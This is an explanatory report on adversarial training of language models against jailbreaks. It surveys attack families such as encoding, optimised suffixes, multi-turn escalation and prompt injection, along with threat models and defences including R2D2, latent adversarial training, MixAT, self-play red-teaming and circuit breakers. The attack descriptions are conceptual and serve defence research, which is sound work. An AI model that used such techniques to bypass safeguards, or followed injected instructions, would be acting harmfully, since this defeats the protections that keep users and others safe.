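# Adversarial training against jailbreaks: how far training on known attacks protects against medium-effort black-box attackers

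## What is a jailbreak, and who is the medium-effort black-box attacker?

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers collect or generate inputs on which a model fails, pair each with the response the model should have given, and train on the pairs. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these inputs are usually jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Companies train both their models and the filters around them on known jailbreaks, hoping to stop later ones too. Their success depends a good deal on the attacker. A defence that stops a curious teenager may do little against a government laboratory. A medium-effort black-box attacker falls between the two, with ordinary access to the model and limited time, money and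 skill.

### Refusals and how they fail

A language model learns most of what it knows from a very large body of text, some of which would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers therefore add a later stage, refusal training, in which the model learns to recognise and decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes such refusals as a widely adopted defence against misuse. Refusal training generally leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and adds a tendency to decline, which can fail on inputs unlike those used in the training.

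*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that a trained model $M$ would normally refuse, applies a transformation $T$ to get a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and sends that instead. The model returns $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, where the judge is a person or another model that decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. The judge does not see $P_j$, because the transformation may hide the request's intent.

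Most of the difficulty is in the word "judge". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that harmful content has no formal definition. For instance, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed will produce harmful text but reveal no new vulnerability.

Attackers have found many transformations. They fall into families, groups of attacks that share a strategy:

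- In role play and related forms of persuasion, the attacker sets the request inside a story, a persona or a claim of authority, so that answering looks legitimate.
- In encoding attacks, the attacker writes the request in a cipher, a less common language or altered spelling that the model can still read but may not recognise as something to refuse.
- For an optimised suffix, a program adjusts a string of text attached to the request, guided by the model's gradients or output probabilities, until the refusal gives way.
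- In attacks by an attacker model, a second language model writes the prompts and can rewrite them after each refusal.
- In multi-turn escalation, the attacker starts with harmless messages and moves towards the forbidden request over the course of a conversation.
- In template mutation, a program takes complete jailbreak prompts and varies their phrases in search of versions that get through.

Xu and colleagues count seven types, because they separate small textual edits from attacks on a model's particular weaknesses, such as its handling of ciphers. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a study from October 2026, compared five of the families on seven fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters). It found that obfuscation, the encoding family, had the highest pooled success rate and worked at least sometimes on every model. The ranking of the models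 depended on how the study measured success.

Attackers also combine techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI. Most were adapted from public sources. They include 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as an invented persona, 17 ways of transforming text or media, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. Even with at most one transformation per attack, these yield more than 100 million combinations. No developer can train on each one, so the value of adversarial training depends on how much a model learns from a sample of them.

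### Success rates, access and universal jailbreaks

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which it gets a harmful answer. An ASR means little without the number of attempts allowed per request. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the ASR is 10% with one attempt per request, about 65% with ten, and over 99% with fifty. Xu and colleagues also object that ASR alone doesn't show whether an attack works again on the next run or carries over to another model, and researchers have proposed more detailed measures.

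An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like anyone using a commercial chatbot or paying for its programming interface (API). This restriction doesn't limit attackers much, since most of the published attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue need only black-box access. White-box attackers hardly need jailbreak prompts. As Wang and colleagues note, somebody who holds the weights can usually break the model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

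A static attack is a fixed prompt, or set of prompts, written without reference to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or searches for against a particular defence, using its responses. Timm and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but call the second kind "dynamic". In their terms, a language model that rewrites a request once, without seeing how the target replies, produces a static attack, while a method that queries the target, looks at the result and tries again is dynamic. They left dynamic methods out of their first test because the repeated search requires far more resources, but they acknowledged that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stall. A defence can therefore score well against static attacks and still be weak. When a prompt found by adaptive search is posted online,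 anyone who copies it to another model is using a static attack.

A single harmful answer is often of little use because a serious project raises many questions. This is why there is interest in universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many harmful requests. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compares them to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. Davies leads a red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers define "universal" differently, so a method that meets one definition could fail another. Timm and colleagues require an ASR above 75% in at least one of five domains of dangerous knowledge. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a filtering system from Anthropic, attackers had to find one strategy for eight target questions, and an answer counted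 if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

### The medium-effort attacker

Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model. Wang and colleagues say a realistic threat model must specify, among other things, what access attackers have, what computing resources they can use, and whether they can query the model repeatedly to find a weakness. This report uses "medium-effort attacker" as a working definition that specifies such details on four axes. It is not an established category, and its boundaries are a matter of judgement.

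| | Someone who pastes a published prompt | Medium-effort attacker | Research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An ordinary account | Ordinary accounts and public tools; sees only inputs and outputs | The same or better, sometimes with the developer's cooperation |
| Skilled time | Minutes | Hours to days | Months, on top of earlier experience |
| Money and queries | Almost none | At most a few thousand dollars, and the queries that this buys | Salaries, custom software, automated querying on a large scale |
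| Account bans | Gives up after one | Can replace a few accounts, and loses time with each | Little concern if the developer has agreed to the test |

Bans matter more than academic work tends to acknowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that realistic black-box attacks should assume a limited number of queries, because a company can patch its model or ban a user in the middle of an attack. An automated search that sends thousands of openly harmful prompts from one account may succeed in a laboratory, but a provider that monitors its traffic may ban the account after an hour.

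Pasting a known jailbreak prompt is becoming less reliable. Timm and colleagues expect verbatim public prompts to do worse because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, but they add that the underlying mechanism still transfers once somebody rewrites the prompt in new words. The ability to do that rewriting is roughly what separates the medium-effort attacker from a lower-effort one who only pastes.

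The upper limit of medium effort is harder to set. Davies describes two models released six months apart. A public attack broke the earlier one in about ten minutes, while the later one took the team more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team more recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and attacked another system with thousands of automated prompts from a custom algorithm. Six or seven hours is well within medium effort, but the team had already spent two years attacking frontier models by the time of Davies's talk, and it brings its own software. A newcomer would probably get less far in the same seven hours, so hours of expert work give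 at best a lower estimate of what the medium-effort attacker needs.

### What image classifiers taught

Adversarial training is older than chatbots and comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to a picture, chosen to maximise a network's error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data, so an attacker did not always need access to the target. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a fast way to produce such pictures in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training on these pictures reduced a network's errors on a standard set of handwritten digits.

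*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described adversarial training as finding the worst small change to each training image, then adjusting the network to label the changed image correctly. It also predicted that a network that resisted one strong gradient-based attack would resist every kind of attack then in use.

Adversarial training held up better than rival defences in its first serious audit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient, which hides a model's weakness from an attack program without removing it. New attacks that worked around the missing gradient broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences of the nine were both forms of adversarial training.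 The stronger one, the 2017 method, still classified 47% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, when the attacker could shift each pixel by about 3% of its range. But Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training on this one kind of change gave only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

Progress since then has been slow and has taken a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary networks score close to 100% on unaltered pictures. They predicted a plateau near 90% from the trend across their training runs, and estimated that matching human performance with existing methods would take some 3,000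 years of computation on 25,000 of the leading chips of the day. The plateau is partly due to the test itself, since about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer look like their original class to people either. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 adversarially trained models for this one test from RobustBench, the public leaderboard. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place there.

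How much of this carries over to chatbots is debatable. The image tests mostly assume a white-box attacker, who is stronger than a chatbot's customer. In the 2017 experiments, the best networks resisted attacks built on other networks much better than direct ones, which is encouraging for a defender who worries only about black-box access. But a jailbreaker may write anything, while an image attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Rando and colleagues add that programs reliably find the worst-case image, whereas in language human experts were still beating automatic search in 2025. Developers have trouble training on the strongest attacks if they cannot generate them automatically.

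### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the first thorough attempt to reach very high reliability in a language task this way. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a deliberately simple task. One model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a second model, a classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. An injury that the classifier missed represented a catastrophe.

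The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors hand-wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples respectively.

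Finding a new failure then took about twice as long. The average rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The final classifier also held up well against attacks aimed at earlier versions. Training did not change performance on ordinary story text, where every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries at a threshold so cautious that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks on the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that these weaknesses had been there from the start and training had not fixed them.

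Later that year, Redwood Research published a much less positive assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that they regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. One researcher had needed around 40 minutes to write a passage that described a grotesque and explicit death but that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize features specific to the contractors' attacks. They declined to call the project a negative result because they had executed it poorly. The models were too small to fit the adversarial examples, contractors had submitted borderline cases instead of flagrant ones, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks, so the same tricks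 kept working.

The absolute times matter more than the doubling for a medium-effort attacker, because someone with a day available still has ample time for an attack that takes 44 minutes instead of 20. However, the contractors could see the classifier's score after every edit, which a chatbot user cannot, and the classifier was tiny by present standards.

### Three claims in one

"Adversarial training protects against jailbreaks" can mean three things, and a defence may achieve one of them without the others.

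The most modest meaning is that training blocks the attacks in the training set. Replaying those attacks with new harmful requests is enough to test this. A stronger meaning is that training also blocks variants that use the same strategy in other words, in another language or combined with another technique. Testing this requires attacks that the developer has deliberately held out of training. Redwood's suspicion about telltale signs and the remark by Timm and colleagues that a mechanism survives the patching of its best-known wording both raise the concern that training may not block variants.

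For a company with a product to defend, the most useful meaning of "protects" is that, after training, a medium-effort attacker with a few days and a few thousand dollars usually fails to find a jailbreak, even though some may still exist. The only direct test is to let such people try. Teaching the model to refuse variants of known attacks helps because it removes the easiest routes, but training would still fail to protect the model in this sense if someone could find a single unfamiliar strategy in an afternoon, however many variants the model had learned to refuse.

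In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a guide for grant applicants that was sceptical of adversarial training. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) called the method a natural approach but said that, in language models, it "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". By this account, training on known attacks protects poorly against variants and new attacks, and it makes the model less capable overall. Open Philanthropy preferred to fund alternatives such as searching for the internal activations that trigger bad behaviour, which doesn't require finding working jailbreaks, and training models to reason about their developer's rules before they answer.

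However, the funder held the method to a stricter standard than resisting medium-effort attackers. It wanted models that never try to break their rules, even in the worst case. This part of its funding also covered only changes to a single model, not the surrounding filters and monitors that companies selling access to their models usually rely on as well.

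## How is a model trained against attacks?

Published methods of adversarial training for language models differ mostly in how they find attacks, because finding a good attack usually takes far more computation than training the model to resist it. Slow searches limit how many attacks a developer can train on, but faster ones may miss the kind of attack a person would write.

### The min-max objective

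Researchers took the basic formula from the 2017 work on image classifiers. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training input, such as a user's request, $y$ is the response the model should give, and $D$ is the collection of such pairs. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the developer chooses to defend against. The model is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training pairs. The inner part of the formula is a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most on each input, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep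 this worst-case loss low on average.

For images, $T(x)$ is usually the set of very small changes to the pixels, and a program can search it by following the gradient. Text is made of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, and a program can only replace one token with another, with no small steps in between. Even if an attacker can only add 20 tokens to the end of a request, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different endings. A practical program therefore finds a strong attack that may not be the strongest, and the training doesn't directly address the attacks that the program misses.

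Jailbreakers also want a harmful answer, whereas an image attacker often succeeds by causing any wrong label. In most language-model versions, the inner search therefore looks for the change that makes one particular harmful answer most likely. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker and the developer are optimising different quantities, but researchers keep the name and the general idea.

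### One training step

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a loss that several later methods borrowed. HarmBench is mainly a benchmark, with 510 harmful requests and a standard way to run attacks on them, but the same paper presents a training method. With small variations, one step goes like this:

1. Take a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ that the model should not give.
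2. Search for an attacked version of the request, $x'$, that makes the current model more likely to produce $\hat{y}$.
3. Take an ordinary question $x_u$ and a good answer to it, $y_u$, from a set of harmless conversations.
4. Compute the loss below and change the weights slightly to reduce it.

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

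In this formula $p_\theta(y\mid x')$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to input $x'$. The toward term rewards refusing. If the attack lowers the probability of a refusal to 0.2, the term is 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 once training raises the probability to 0.9. The away term penalises the harmful answer, but it would not be enough alone because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many other ways. The utility term preserves normal behaviour. Without it, according to Xhonneux and colleagues, a model can learn to refuse everything, which fully satisfies the other two terms.

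The exact form of the away term has a large effect. Mazeika and colleagues wrote it as $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x'))$, which is almost zero once the harmful answer is unlikely, so making that answer even less likely barely reduces the loss. The version above keeps falling as the probability shrinks, and Xhonneux and colleagues had to add cut-offs to stop training from going too far. They still preferred this version because they could not get a model that was both robust and useful with Mazeika and colleagues' form.

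### Searching for tokens: R2D2

The HarmBench method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), generates its attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known program for producing optimised suffixes. GCG starts with a string of tokens, uses the model's gradients to pick promising replacements, tests them and keeps the ones that make the harmful answer more likely. GCG needs white-box access, which a developer has to its own model.

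Earlier researchers had trained models on a fixed list of attack prompts and found little benefit. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to update the attacks as the model changed, but GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. So they kept a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each of 500 training steps, they drew eight from the pool, improved each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, then a standard data-centre chip.

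After R2D2 training, Mistral 7B, a small open model, resisted GCG on all but 5.9% of requests. GCG succeeded on 30.2% and 31.8% of requests against the next most robust models, two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Across all the attacks tested, the R2D2 model had the third-lowest average attack success rate in the benchmark, which covered 33 models and 18 attack methods. It scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a comparable model.

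The improvement was smaller for attacks that looked unlike GCG. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, matter a good deal for black-box attackers because neither needs the target's weights. In PAIR, a second language model writes a jailbreak, then uses the target's reply to write another attempt. TAP is similar but explores several branches of attempts at once. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may have to train on several different kinds of attack, and most of the later methods are designed to do so with less computation than GCG requires.

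### Perturbing embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers directly. Because the numbers can change by any amount, a program can follow the gradient as it would with an image. Their training used ten gradient steps for each attack, while GCG's default settings need about 2,570 evaluations of the model. The permitted set $T(x)$ contains every change that moves each token's embedding by no more than a fixed distance, which was 5 to 10% of the average embedding's size. Most of the changed embeddings match no real token, so nobody could type these attacks into a chatbot. Xhonneux and colleagues hoped that a model which resists them would also resist attacks made of words.

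Their main method, CAT, uses the three-part loss described above. A variant called CAPO does without the harmless conversations. It compares the model being trained, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x')}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')}{p_0(\hat{y}\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer when under attack than the original model does without an attack. The loss is lowest when $h$ equals a target set by the constant $\beta$ and increases when $h$ goes beyond it, so training is less likely to make the model refuse everything.

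Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a program that evolves complete jailbreak prompts. They used only 40 harmful requests because the attacks take a lot of compute. The results varied a lot between models. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to zero, but PAIR's only fell from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5% on the same model, but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, none of the three attacks worked after CAPO.

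One control experiment supports the idea that training on the attacks is what improved robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without perturbations, robustness did not improve. But they also noticed that their models and R2D2's had partly learnt the grammar of the training requests, which were nearly all commands, so asking for the same thing as a polite question could get a different response.

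They estimate that CAT takes 299 times less computation than R2D2. This is probably too high, because they assumed that R2D2 ran for 2,000 steps with 256 attacks in each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight attacks in each. The gap in running time also appears smaller. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours, while a later reproduction of CAT on a similar model took about 13 chip-hours on the same type of chip.

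### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack deeper in the model, to its activations. These are the intermediate numbers that the layers between the embeddings and the answer compute to represent the text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning hides harmful abilities without removing them, and that activations represent concepts more abstractly than tokens do. Perturbing activations might therefore trigger the harmful behaviour directly, whatever wording would have led to it.

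Suppose $f_\theta$ now stands for the part of the model that turns text into activations, and $g_\theta$ for the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely, and the developer then trains the model to give the safe answer $y$ anyway:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\hat{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),y\big)$$

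Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers spread evenly through the model, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. They changed only the activations at the positions of the user's request. In their strongest version, they also perturbed the embeddings.

They compared this version with plain refusal training on Llama 3 8B, using six attacks: a direct request; prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer; PAIR; GCG; an older token search called AutoPrompt; and GCG combined with a long list of examples of the model complying. Prefilling worked on 48.8% of requests before any extra training, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after LAT. For GCG, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. PAIR is the most relevant of the six to a black-box attacker, and its success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after refusal training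 but fell to 3.3% after LAT. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The true success rates may be lower still. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of those their automatic judge counted as successful jailbreaks were false positives. But when they attacked the model manually, they found prompting strategies that worked.

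LAT needed about nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. The difference in chip-hours was much smaller than this 700-fold difference in passes, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many chip-hours as LAT.

### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

CAT perturbs the embeddings of a plain harmful request, so its attacks all lie close to that request. A jailbreak that hides the request in a story or an appeal to authority may be much further away. *MIXAT* (2025) presents mixed adversarial training (MixAT), which perturbs the embeddings of a paraphrased request in about half the training batches and those of the plain request, as CAT does, in the rest. The paraphrases come from an existing attack called PAP, which rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. MixAT uses the same three-part loss.

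*MIXAT* also uses a stricter measure of success. It tests each of 40 requests with seven attacks (direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and a set of jailbreaks written by people) and counts the request as broken if at least one attack works. This is closer to what a defence has to withstand than an average over the attacks, because a real attacker who fails with one method will usually try another. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, with *MIXAT*'s estimates of what each training run costs.

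| Training method | Attacks used in training | Estimated cost | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | At least one of seven succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | None | 97.5% | 85% | 100% |
| R2D2 | Token search | $192 | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | Perturbed embeddings | $20 | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| LAT | Perturbed activations | $8 | 85% | 45% | 97.5% |
| MixAT | Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings | $11 | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
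| MixAT with GCG | The same, plus some token search | $80 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but at least one attack still worked on more than three-quarters of the requests. The row for LAT is probably unfair to the method, because there was no public LAT version of Zephyr and it was hard to balance robustness and usefulness when training one for the comparison. On Llama 3 8B, for which Sheshadri and colleagues had released a LAT model, at least one attack succeeded against LAT on 40% of requests, against CAT on 82.5% and against MixAT on 25%. On a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, MixAT reduced the figure from 100% to 7.5%.

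Two variations help explain why the method works. Training on paraphrases and perturbations separately, in alternating batches, gave a rate of 37.5% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 25% when they were combined, so part of the benefit comes from applying one on top of the other. When the program instead generated all the attacks in advance against the untrained model, the rate rose to 52.5%. Attacks apparently become much less useful for training once the model has changed. The more robust models also refused more harmless requests.

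The most expensive run in the table cost less than $200, so a university laboratory could afford any of them. But the models are tiny by current standards, and *MIXAT* found that costs rose roughly in proportion to model size.

### Collected and generated jailbreaks

Perturbing a model's internals produces attacks that nobody can read. Developers can also collect jailbreaks written in ordinary language and train on those, much as Redwood Research did with its contractors' stories. The loss can be as simple as $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')$, where $x'$ is a jailbreak from the collection and $y$ is the response the model should have given. No search takes place during training, so each step takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and the main expense is assembling the collection.

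One source of attacks for training is jailbreaks written by the public. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted tactics from these jailbreaks, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, and used them to build a training set called WildJailbreak. The set also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that a model trained on it can't rely on surface features to tell them apart. Other researchers have since used WildJailbreak for both training and testing.

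Attacks for training can also come from a program that searches for varied prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) builds an archive of attack prompts using quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories instead of a single best example overall. The experiments covered safety, cybersecurity and question answering on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Fine-tuning on the generated prompts made models more resistant to further attacks without harming their general performance.

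A collection like this appeals to companies worried about medium-effort attackers because it contains the kind of attacks such people write. Its weakness is that it is fixed. The *MIXAT* experiment with attacks prepared in advance suggests how much this can reduce protection, although those attacks came from one program and a broad collection might stay effective for longer.

### Training an attacker alongside the defender

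Self-play is one way to keep natural-language attacks up to date. One language model, the attacker, writes jailbreaks and another, the defender, responds to them. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and trains it to score higher. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker scores lower with it and has to find another.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both parts. Their system, Self-RedTeam, is built around this objective:

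$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big], \qquad a \text{ drawn from } A,\quad d \text{ drawn from } D(a)$$

In each round, the attacker receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as a prompt. The defender replies, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. The defender is trained to raise this score and the attacker to lower it. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the attacker can also win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. The attacker loses points if its rewriting changes whether the request is harmful. The attacker and defender can both reason privately before they write.

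Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. An answer counts as safe if the judge model scores it at zero or above. A plain refusal always scores zero, so a defender at equilibrium must average at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time, so the game would not be at equilibrium. They acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

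The measured gains were smaller than the theorem suggests. The experiments covered five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with training starting from 26,000 WildJailbreak prompts. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the success rate of WildJailbreak's test attacks fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. When the same model was trained only as a defender, on fixed attacks, the rate was 50.5%. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, in which a team of AI agents plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still worked on 66% of requests, down from 76%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, matches a result for harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, which Llama 3.1 8B had granted only 6.3% of the time before the training.

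Self-play produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, under a classification based on WildTeaming's list. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Self-play took 44 to 48% more training time than training the defender alone, but this difference disappeared when both versions also included a phase of ordinary fine-tuning.

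### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI has used the same idea on a far larger scale. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training the model took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models, and call it the largest safety training run ever documented. OpenAI has trained each main model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

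GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each round it receives a goal, a place to insert its attack and a tool for trying drafts on the defending model. It can read the defender's response, revise the draft and try again before submitting a final version. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it often sees the defender's token probabilities and feedback from judge models, which is more than an ordinary customer gets. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by editing a file that a real attacker could not reach.

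In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learnt to probe each defender.

Most of this work concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Human experts were still beating automatic search in 2025, but GPT-Red has since found working attacks in more cases than human contestants had on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

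GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, became much harder to fool in this way. One of the strongest attacks imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted a set of these attacks 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted them 95.9% of the time. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the contest scenarios.

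OpenAI discloses less about jailbreaks. GPT-Red trains on them, both in single messages and over several turns. The attacker tries to steer a conversation towards forbidden help, and its score depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. An attack gets no reward if it already contains the harmful material and merely asks the model to translate or reformat it, or if it doesn't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. The second rule may exclude some of the stranger-looking inputs that real jailbreakers try. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks and on multi-turn attacks. The results they give for GPT-5.6 are for prompt injection, so they show that self-play can work at the scale of a commercial model but don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks.

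Other developers use related methods. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety-testing report published with that model, as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning. They say developers usually reward a model for resisting attacks written by human testers, generated by other models or taken from real use. They consider these collections of attacks too small and say that models soon overfit to the patterns in them.

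### Circuit breakers

The main alternative to adversarial training targets the model's harmful output instead of searching for attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) note that there are endless ways to ask for something harmful, but that all successful jailbreaks end with the model producing harmful text. They therefore train the model so that, once it begins to produce such text, its internal activations become useless for continuing it. The answer then breaks off or turns into nonsense, whatever the prompt was.

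The method needs two sets of examples. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model's existing refusals don't get in the way. The other contains ordinary conversations and examples of behaviour that should stay the same. For a harmful example $x_s$ and an ordinary example $x_r$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\big(0,\;\cos(r_0(x_s),\,r_\theta(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2$$

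where $r_0$ stands for the activations of the original model and $r_\theta$ for those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_s$ turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction until they have nothing in common with it. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ and gradually shifts it until the two count equally.

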